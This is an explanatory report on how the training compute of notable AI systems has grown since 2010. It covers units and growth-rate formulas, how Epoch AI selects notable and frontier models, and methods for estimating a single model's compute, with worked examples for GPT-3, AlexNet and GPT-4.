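# Growth of training compute in milestone AI systems since 2010

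## What training compute measures and what a six-month doubling means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Researchers use it to measure the scale of AI development because they can estimate it for systems built decades apart and for very different purposes. The training compute of well-known systems has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since about 2010, doubling about every six months. Much of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose public database covers more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950.

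### Models, training and operations

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Most current models are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Most of the parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections between units. Training is the search for good parameter values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that examples pass through the network and, when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. For a leading model, the first and longest stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

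Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so that one format can hold very large and very small values. By convention, the count covers only the final run that produced the released model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that developers seldom publish how much compute their experiments and abandoned runs used.

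Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the model computes an answer to a new input. Language models read and write text in tokens, which the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission of the US Congress, defines as whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token in inference, and roughly six in training. The extra four come from a backward pass through the network, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so it needs about 350 billion FLOP per token in inference and needed about a trillion per token in training.

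Training happens once, though, while inference, which training compute excludes, continues for as long as people use the model. By the same rule, a model that has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it did in training has used as much compute for inference as for training.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and petaflop/s-days

FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a training run, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip performs them. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That is nearly two petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP). Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) put GPT-3's training at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. One H100 running at its full rated speed would need almost five years to perform that many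 operations. In practice it would take longer, because training runs achieve only part of the rated speed and more precise number formats are slower.

Papers from around 2020 often use a third unit, the petaflop/s-day: the work that a machine does in one day at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. OpenAI (2018), in the blog post *AI and Compute* by Amodei and Hernandez, compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which likewise multiplies a rate by a time to give an amount. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

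1 petaflop/s-day = 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

GPT-3's total comes to about 3,500 of these units.

The notation is easy to misread. "FLOPs" with a small s is usually a plural and "FLOPS" is usually a speed, but usage varies, sometimes within one document. In the OpenAI post's worked examples, "PF" means a chip's speed on one line and a total of 10<sup>15</sup> operations on the next. Our World in Data's widely used chart, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, gives totals in petaFLOP, so GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP appears as 300 million. Mistaking petaFLOP for petaflop/s-days overstates the total by a factor of 86,400.

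### Logarithmic scales and rates of growth

The numbers span too wide a range to show clearly on a chart with a linear scale. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people take as the start of the deep-learning boom, used about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP by OpenAI's estimate. An H100 at its rated speed could do that in about four minutes. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its findings, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet. If a linear chart showed Grok 4 one metre above the axis, GPT-3 would be about half a millimetre above it and AlexNet a nanometre.

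Charts of training compute use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. The step from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> takes up the same space as the step from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, and each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line gives its growth rate. The scale also makes large differences look small, so two models that appear close together may differ threefold in compute.

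Authors report the growth rate in three ways. Let *T* be the doubling time in months, *g* the factor by which compute multiplies in a year, and *m* the number of orders of magnitude it gains in a year. A year contains 12/*T* doublings, so

*g* = 2<sup>12/*T*</sup>,  *T* = 12 × log 2 / log *g*,  *m* = log<sub>10</sub> *g* ≈ 3.61/*T*.

The table applies these formulas to the rates that come up most often in the literature.

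| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | 42 billion× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | 9.8 million× |
| 5.7 months | 4.3× | 0.63 | 2.2 million× |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | 1.05 million× |
| 10 months | 2.3× | 0.36 | 4,100× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | 32× |

A range of "four- to fivefold" growth a year is fairly precise as a description of a few years but loose as a forecast for a decade. The doubling times for 4× and 5× annual growth differ by less than four weeks, yet after ten years the faster trend is ahead by a factor of 9.3. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, Epoch AI extrapolated both rates to December 2023 and got 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the slower rate and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the faster. Its estimate for Gemini Ultra, the large Google model announced that month, was 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

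Rounding can also make a published growth rate and doubling time disagree. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists the trend before 2010 as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year with a doubling time of 21.3 months, but converting the rounded 0.2 gives 18 months. Where a source prints both figures, the doubling time is safer to use.

The formulas also help check published claims. In its summary of that paper, Epoch AI wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, with a doubling time of five to six months. Twelve years of six-month doublings give a factor of only 17 million, and five-month doublings give about 470 million. The two statements probably measure different things. The factor of 10 billion could plausibly be the difference between a small system of 2010 and the largest of 2022, whereas the doubling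 time comes from the slope of a line through the whole field. Individual models may lie far above or below that line.

### The claim, and the reasons for tracking it

The training compute of notable AI models has grown by about 4.4× a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* in September 2025, which means it has doubled roughly every six months. This growth is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore first described a yearly doubling in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. People often simplify the law to a doubling of computing performance every two years, which Sevilla and colleagues found roughly matches the growth of training compute before 2010. Over ten years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about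 a million. Better chips alone cannot account for that gap, and according to Epoch AI most of the growth came from higher spending.

Forecasters track training compute partly because they can measure it. OpenAI's post named three drivers of progress (algorithms, data and compute) and called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with the other two. It also argued for counting compute per model, because the amount used to train a single model is a better guide to how powerful the best models are than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre.

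The other reason is that compute correlates with performance. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, the error they make in predicting the next token. When model size and data were well chosen, the loss fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent, whatever the starting point, which is another reason to think about compute in orders of magnitude. The EU's AI Act also uses training compute, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists the measure's practical advantages: a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders may be able to verify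 it without seeing the model, and it rises with the money spent.

Training compute remains a good measure of how much work went into making a model, but it has become a weaker and less certain guide to what the model can do. A lower loss does not necessarily make a model correspondingly more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its improvements were in line with scaling laws. The report also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, the later stages that refine a model, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. In principle, training compute includes post-training, which can be a substantial share. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 per cent of the compute budget for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Training compute excludes the computation a model does when answering.

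### Capacity, cost and effective compute

Three other quantities also grow exponentially, and press reports and policy papers easily mix them up with training compute.

The world's total computing capacity, meaning the combined speed in FLOP/s of all existing AI chips, is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. It puts growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5× a year, a doubling every nine months. Those sales add to the total stock, which grew 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Only a fraction of the stock is used to train any one model. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, and those laboratories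 also need chips for experiments and for serving users. The compute used in the largest runs can grow faster than total capacity for some years if the runs take a larger share of the chips or last longer, but neither the share nor the duration can keep increasing indefinitely.

Training cost also rises more slowly than compute because each operation keeps getting cheaper. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, Cottier and Rahman (2024) found a rate equivalent to 2.8× a year for the largest models. Epoch AI's newer figure is 3.5× a year. Epoch AI also reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the yearly growth in compute, although the two figures cover different years.

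Effective compute adjusts the physical count of operations for better algorithms. It is harder to measure because it is partly hypothetical. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a simple example in which new methods each year halve the operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute then doubles every 12 months even if physical compute doesn't grow. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Combined with physical growth of 4× a year, the central estimate gives growth of nearly 11× a year, and the interval gives a range of about 7× to 25×.

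An elevenfold yearly increase is a doubling every three and a half months. OpenAI reported almost the same rate in 2018 for physical compute alone, so readers need to check which quantity a figure of this size describes. The two factors may also not be separate enough to multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured efficiency gains may result from larger compute budgets, since some methods help mainly at large scale. If so, slower growth in physical compute would also slow the algorithmic gains.

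## Choosing which systems to count

Nobody has a complete list of the machine-learning models that people have trained. A growth rate for all of them would mean little, because small experiments and student projects would dominate it. Anyone who measures the trend in training compute must first choose a group of systems, and different groups are useful for different questions.

### Samples and the questions they answer

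The widest sample in use is Epoch AI's full database, which held 3,731 models in late 2026 according to *Records*, its guide to the data fields. The database is useful for counting the models above a given amount of compute. It is not a random sample of the field, because Epoch AI also adds models that its staff find while studying other subjects, such as algorithmic progress or AI for biology. An average over the whole database would therefore partly reflect what the staff were studying.

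Most studies use milestone systems, which Epoch AI now calls notable models. There were 1,128 of them in late 2026. Data on these systems show how much compute went into the work that mattered to the field. The headline growth rate of 4.4× a year is for this group.

Forecasters and regulators usually care more about the frontier, meaning the models that used the most compute at the time. For its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated frontier growth rates from models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. It preferred this rule to an earlier definition because the ranking is less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. Epoch's database page also defined the frontier as the top ten in July 2026, but by November it used the top five, which leaves 138 models.

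Counting only record-setting models shows just the most compute that anyone has yet used to train a single model. Sevilla and colleagues found only 26 such models between 1952 and 2022, after excluding two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. They advise against fitting trends to records, because a few exceptionally expensive projects dominate the result.

Samples can also cover one developer, field or country. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI used only models that had at some point ranked in the company's own top ten. To compare China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI dropped the notability requirement, took the top ten by compute on each side, and then kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018. Such samples are often small. Sevilla and colleagues had 36 language systems and 25 vision systems but only 13 game-playing systems, in which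 they found no consistent trend. The choice of sample changes the measured growth rate, in some cases by a factor of two.

### The criteria in 2022 and now

Sevilla and colleagues required a milestone system to include an explicit learning component, show experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, or deployment in a notable context. They found these tests hard to apply to models from 2020 onward, so for those they made what they call "a subjective selection".

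Epoch AI later opened its database to any documented learning system and made notability a label that users could filter by. The *Epoch Database Guide*, whose edit history runs to February 2024, describes these rules. The current rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, raise the citation threshold for notability and make a high training cost sufficient on its own.

| | Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Epoch AI, early 2024 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
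|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for entry | Learning component, experimental results, advance on the state of the art | Reliable documentation, learning component, mandatory fields complete | Reliable documentation, learning component, a model that someone actually trained |
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Performance | Important advance on the state of the art | Improvement on a recognised benchmark | State of the art, normally on a recognised benchmark |
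| History | Historical importance | Historical relevance | Historical significance |
| Use | Notable deployment | Significant use | Over one million monthly users |
| Training cost | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the most expensive model to date if that is more |
| Judgement | Subjective selection from 2020 on | No separate provision | Staff may add models of equal notability |

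Epoch AI recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. It also accepts other convincing evidence, and counts GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, as state of the art because of a comparison with other weather models on a database that is not itself a benchmark. Among older work, it includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, but excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of system, however important, because it involved no trained model.

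The dates of the two main changes, the higher citation bar and the new cost criterion, are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the database's move to a new website on 19 June 2024, a clearer definition of frontier models on 2 May 2025, and the expansion of the documentation from notable models to all models on 22 July 2025, but these entries mention neither change. Epoch AI's trend study of May 2024 still listed 1,000 citations and no cost criterion. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists high training costs and dates from when the database had just over 800 notable models, the same number Epoch AI gave when it announced the new website. Epoch AI therefore probably added the cost criterion around the middle of 2024. The criterion was certainly in place by 30 May 2025, when *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) included it. Epoch AI raised the citation bar some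 time between May 2024 and June 2026.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's main database page still gave the old threshold of 1,000 citations, and it listed cost as a ground for notability in one answer but not in another. For anyone trying to reproduce a result, the field in the downloaded data that records which criteria each model met is a more reliable source.

### Llama 2-70B under the old and new rules

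Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, shows how much the wording of the conditions matters. It learns, and Meta published experiments with it, but it is doubtful that it advanced the state of the art. Meta reported that the chat versions beat other open-source chat models on most benchmarks and might be a suitable substitute for closed ones, which is not a claim to lead the field. Epoch AI does not label the model as state of the art either. It would fail a strict reading of the 2022 conditions, however many people cited it. In practice it would probably have been included, because the 2022 researchers used their own judgement for recent models.

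By early 2024, a system could qualify through significant use or historical relevance without advancing the state of the art. Under the current rules, Epoch AI lists four grounds for including Llama 2-70B: historical significance, significant use, citations and training cost. Its paper has 16,911 citations, more than three times the new minimum.

On the day of release, though, the model had no citations, and nobody could yet know how widely people would use it or whether it would matter historically. Cost was the only criterion on the list that an outsider could assess almost at once, and the model only just met it. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $1,102,561, and an estimate 10 per cent lower would have fallen below the threshold. The figure covers hardware depreciation during training plus energy, and comes to about 64 cents for each of the 1.72 million chip-hours that Meta reported. Other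 accounting methods give different figures. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also considers cloud rental prices and staff expenses.

### Selecting on cost

The cost of a training run is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the price per operation. Selecting expensive models therefore largely means selecting models that used a lot of compute, which is the quantity the study measures. Citations and user numbers are also related to compute, but much less directly.

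The rule adds expensive models that would otherwise be missing. It does not exclude cheap ones, because a model needs only one ground to qualify. Hardly any early deep-learning systems cost a million dollars (AlexNet's developers trained it on two consumer graphics cards), so the additions fall mostly in recent years and tend to make the trend line steeper. If they were spread evenly across the years, they would raise the line without changing its slope.

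A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the average notable model, measured on a logarithmic scale, used 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in 2015 and 10<sup>24</sup> in 2024, which is growth of 3.6× a year. If the cost rule doubles the number of models in the 2024 sample and the added models average 10<sup>25.5</sup> FLOP, the 2024 average rises to 10<sup>24.75</sup> and the growth rate to 4.4× a year, even though developers trained the same models.

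The second half of the rule, the 1 per cent clause, keeps the cost threshold from falling too far behind the frontier. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. At that rate, a fixed threshold of $1 million would fall about 80-fold relative to the frontier in five years, and more and more ordinary models would meet it. The clause takes effect once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million, and from then on the threshold rises in proportion to the record. Grok 4 used about 600 times as much compute as Llama 2-70B and, even allowing for cheaper chips, must have cost a few hundred times as much, so a new model with Llama 2-70B's budget would no longer qualify on cost. Models that qualify on cost alone therefore always cost at least 1 per cent of the record, and over a long enough period their growth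 has to follow the frontier's.

The direction of the overall bias is less clear. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger share of big, recent models to lengthen the estimated doubling time, because in their data, training compute for the largest models had grown more slowly than for the rest since about 2016. The effect depends on when the added models appeared, since big models steepen the trend line if they come at the end of the period but can flatten it if they form a slow-growing group throughout. An analyst has to check this in the data.

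Compute also affects selection in ways other than through cost. When a developer releases several versions of a model, Epoch AI prefers to include the one that used the most compute. This limits near-duplicates in the sample but tilts it towards higher compute. The state-of-the-art criterion tends to do the same wherever larger models perform better.

The cost rule still has a good practical justification. Papers take years to collect 5,000 citations, and many commercial models have no paper to cite. User numbers are often private. Without a test that works on new releases, the people running the database have to decide which ones look important, as the authors did in 2022, and a model's size probably influences that decision anyway. With a stated threshold, others can at least see that influence and remove it by dropping every model that qualifies only on cost and fitting the line again.

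The objection matters more for claims about notable models in general than for claims about frontier models. A frontier sample selects on compute by definition, so a rule that helps catch expensive models makes it more complete. In a sample of notable models, part of the measured growth may come from gradually including more models because they are large.

### How entries get in, and who checks them

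The 2022 paper drew its systems from literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets, the most-cited papers at leading conferences, Papers With Code (a website that tracked benchmark results), and suggestions from individuals. Epoch AI still uses such sources, along with a weekly automated web search for new releases. It aims to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that compute estimates often come later still, because some take considerable work.

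According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, in early 2024 staff and contractors could add entries directly, and volunteers could submit them through a public form. The database manager reviewed outside submissions before they were added. Reviewers checked that the required fields were complete and the values plausible, but did not have to repeat every calculation. The guide recommended thorough spot checks on new contributors. Epoch AI also arranged periodic spot checks of existing entries and offered to pay people who identified missing systems.

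The reviewers' checklist included whether a model used much more or much less compute than others from the same year. This is a sensible way to catch a misplaced factor of a thousand. But an entry far from the trend therefore gets more scrutiny than an equally mistaken entry close to it, which could make the trend look slightly more regular than it is.

The database has grown quickly, although the published totals do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI's 2018 analysis used 15 systems, and the 2022 study had compute estimates for 123. By May 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates. The new website opened the following month with more than 800 notable models, many without an estimate. In late 2026 the database had 3,731 models of every kind, and 1,429 of them, or 38 per cent, had a figure for training compute. Trends in notable models are based on a smaller sample, because they include only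 notable models that have an estimate.

The list of notable models changes even for past years, because Epoch AI adds older models when it finds them and updates most citation counts every month. A paper from 2017 can therefore become notable in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which takes its model counts from a copy of this database dated 12 February 2026, warns that its yearly totals may not match those in the previous edition. Two studies that cite "Epoch AI's notable models" may likewise have used noticeably different lists.

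### What is missing

Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 language entries and 536 vision entries in June 2026. It is thinner for 2010 to 2018 and for specialised areas such as audio generation. Only 215 entries predate 2010, and these come mainly from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search.

A gap of this kind does not necessarily distort a growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues point out that if a dataset misses the same proportion of small, little-cited projects in every period, adding them would lower the whole trend line but not change its slope. A proportion that changes over time can distort the slope. They expected obscure papers to be easier to find from recent years than from decades ago, so a larger dataset would mainly add recent models trained with little compute.

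Unannounced models are absent. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to become public after some delay, but smaller ones may not. Sevilla and colleagues also acknowledged biases towards work in English and towards academic publications, since less information is available about closed commercial systems. They thought the language bias was minor because most scientific research is published in English, but that reasoning is weaker for commercial products, which a company may announce only in its home market.

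Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia, and the rest from collaborations and other organisations. Universities still train models, but these now seldom meet the criteria, and a threshold of 5,000 citations makes it harder for recent academic work to qualify. A trend from 2010 to 2025 therefore begins with a sample in which research papers played a much larger part and ends with one made up almost entirely of company releases.

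In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute, but considered only 156 of them notable. Most of the others were too far behind the frontier to attract attention, so the sample under-represents organisations that train large but unremarkable models.

Finally, a notable model without a compute estimate cannot appear on the chart. For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models, excluding further-trained versions of existing models, and had compute figures for 44. Since 2010 the number with figures has grown by 18 per cent a year and the total by 12 per cent, so coverage has improved over the long run. The remaining gaps are not random, because some papers omit details such as training time and several leading developers no longer publish the information needed to estimate compute.

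## Estimating the training compute of one system

Few developers publish a total for training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it from what the developer does disclose. The developer's own total is the best evidence. Without one, an analyst can count the operations from the model's design and data, multiply the speed of the chips by the training time, work back from the cost or, as a last resort, use benchmark scores. Errors range from perhaps 30 per cent for a careful developer's figure to a factor of ten or more for a guess based on leaks.

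### Figures from the developer

Inflection AI, a US start-up, reported using 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train its language model Inflection-2 when it announced the model, and Epoch AI lists the same figure. Developers rarely announce such totals, and Erben and colleagues note that those who do seldom explain their method. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asks researchers to report training compute consistently.

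Even a developer's own figure is approximate, because driver settings, software optimisations and the chip's instruction set all affect how many operations the hardware performs. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act let developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent, as long as they document their assumptions. The Commission also promises to protect the trade secrets it receives while supervising developers, so the law may not make more compute figures public.

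Some developers disclose a model's training compute only by comparison with another model. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI has never published a total for GPT-4, so the calculation depends on an estimate. Using Epoch AI's estimate gives 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for Inflection-2.5. That is less than the figure for Inflection-2, although the newer model did better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and listed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

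### Counting the operations

A neural network does most of its arithmetic in layers that compute weighted sums. Suppose a layer connects *n* input units to *m* output units. Each output requires *n* multiplications, one for each input and its weight, and about *n* additions to sum the results. The layer has *nm* weights and performs about 2*nm* operations, or two per weight.

The factor of two depends on a convention. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the following addition as a single instruction, and some software tools count the pair as one operation. Manufacturers count the pair as two when they rate a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows the manufacturers, so figures given in multiply-adds have to be doubled.

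Training adds the backward pass. For each layer, the algorithm calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as many, and the two passes together take about three times as many as the forward pass alone. The total is slightly lower in practice because the first layer has no layer before it and can skip the second calculation. Adjusting the weights also takes some arithmetic, but developers usually do it once for a large batch of examples, so its share is negligible.

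Two operations per weight, multiplied by three, gives the six that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. For a language model with *N* parameters that processes *D* tokens in training, total compute *C* is therefore

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

*D* is the number of tokens processed during training, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the developer passed a dataset of 61 billion tokens through a 2.6-billion-parameter model 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Using the dataset size as *D* would make the compute estimate 164 times too small.

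The choice of *N* also matters, because some parameters are used in more arithmetic than others. The original transformer of 2017, the design behind most current language models, had 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. The rule gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database's methods, adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Most of the difference comes from about 60 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into lists of numbers. Looking up an entry requires no arithmetic, and leaving those parameters out lowers the rule's estimate to 6.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

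Counting six operations per parameter per image underestimates the training compute of image-recognition networks, because they apply the same small sets of weights at many positions in the picture. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters but performs 750 million multiply-adds per image, so this method would understate its compute by a factor of about 12. For such networks, analysts count connections instead of parameters, or add up the operations in each layer.

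The rule also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in a text. This computation increases with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, Erben and colleagues compare the simple rule's 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a difference of about 6 per cent. Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5 per cent of it. Estimating the compute of a model trained mainly on very long texts would require the detailed calculation.

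### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts perform no operations for that token in either the forward or the backward pass, so *N* in the formula must be the number of active parameters, those used for a single token.

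The correction can be large. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, described GPT-4 in 2023 as a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters. The leaked details put the total at about 1.8 trillion, with about 280 billion active for each token, and the training data at 13 trillion tokens. The active parameters give

6 × (2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

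while the full 1.8 trillion would give 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than six times as much. Companies often advertise the total number of parameters, so this is an easy mistake to make.

The estimate also needs adjusting when a developer adds new abilities to an existing model and keeps some of its parameters fixed. According to Erben and colleagues, each fixed parameter requires four operations per token instead of six, because the algorithm does not calculate how to change it.

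### Chips multiplied by time

When the design or the data is secret, the hardware may still be known. The calculation is

*C* = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves.

OpenAI's appendix of 2018 works out AlexNet's compute by both methods. Its developers had reported five to six days of training on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 33 per cent:

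2 × (1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × (5.5 × 86,400) × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

To count the operations, OpenAI multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the data, 750 million multiply-adds, two operations per multiply-add, and a factor of three to cover the forward and backward passes. It reported a result of 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, though the rounded inputs give 0.0056. The results of the two methods differ by about 7 per cent. This close agreement is partly luck, because the hardware method would have given 0.0087 if OpenAI had assumed a utilisation of 50 per cent.

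The same appendix gives training compute estimates for four other systems by both methods. The figures are in petaflop/s-days, and the last column is the ratio of the larger estimate to the smaller.

| System | Counting operations | Chips × time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (image recognition) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
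| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

Erben and colleagues made the same comparison for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The developers of these models disclosed enough for both calculations, so the agreement is probably better than it would be for models whose developers disclose less.

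Missing information can affect an estimate far more than the choice of method. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI knew the hardware and training time only of a research version, which implied about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but made one pass through it instead of ten, so OpenAI reasoned that it took 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the research figure by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, and recorded 79 petaflop/s-days.

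### GPT-4 from leaked figures

SemiAnalysis is also the origin of the usual hardware figures for GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* credits it with the estimate that OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked details, adds a utilisation of 32 to 36 per cent and blames the low figure partly on failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With 95 days and a utilisation of one-third,

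25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI's estimate is also 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the leak itself gives 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

These figures agree with each other and with the count from active parameters, but they are not independent. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days and 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 100. Dividing the leaked total by these gives 35 and 32 per cent, almost exactly the utilisation in the leak. Somebody probably counted the operations first and derived the utilisation from the count, so multiplying by the utilisation would only recover the original number. Still, if the number of chips and the duration are right, GPT-4 cannot have used more than about 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Later sources such as *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training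 runs* (Lee, 2025) repeat the duration without adding independent evidence. Lee takes it from Epoch AI's database.

### Number formats and utilisation

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed. Assuming the wrong format therefore causes an error of at least a factor of two, and more if the chip has special circuits for one format. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one Nvidia V100. The MedBERT paper does not report the format or whether those circuits were used, so the compute estimate has a fourfold uncertainty even though the hardware and duration are known.

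When a paper does not mention the number format, the analyst has to guess it from the date and the developer. Epoch AI assumes 32-bit numbers for most work before 2019 and 16-bit for large models from companies, which have engineers to make the faster formats work. It is more cautious about academic projects because it asked some PhD students how they optimised their training, and most said they did not try.

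Nvidia's datasheets also list speeds that assume sparsity, meaning that a fixed share of the weights is zero and the chip can skip them. These speeds are twice as high as those without sparsity and seldom apply to training. For the H100, the 16-bit speed is 1,979 teraFLOP/s with sparsity and 989 without it.

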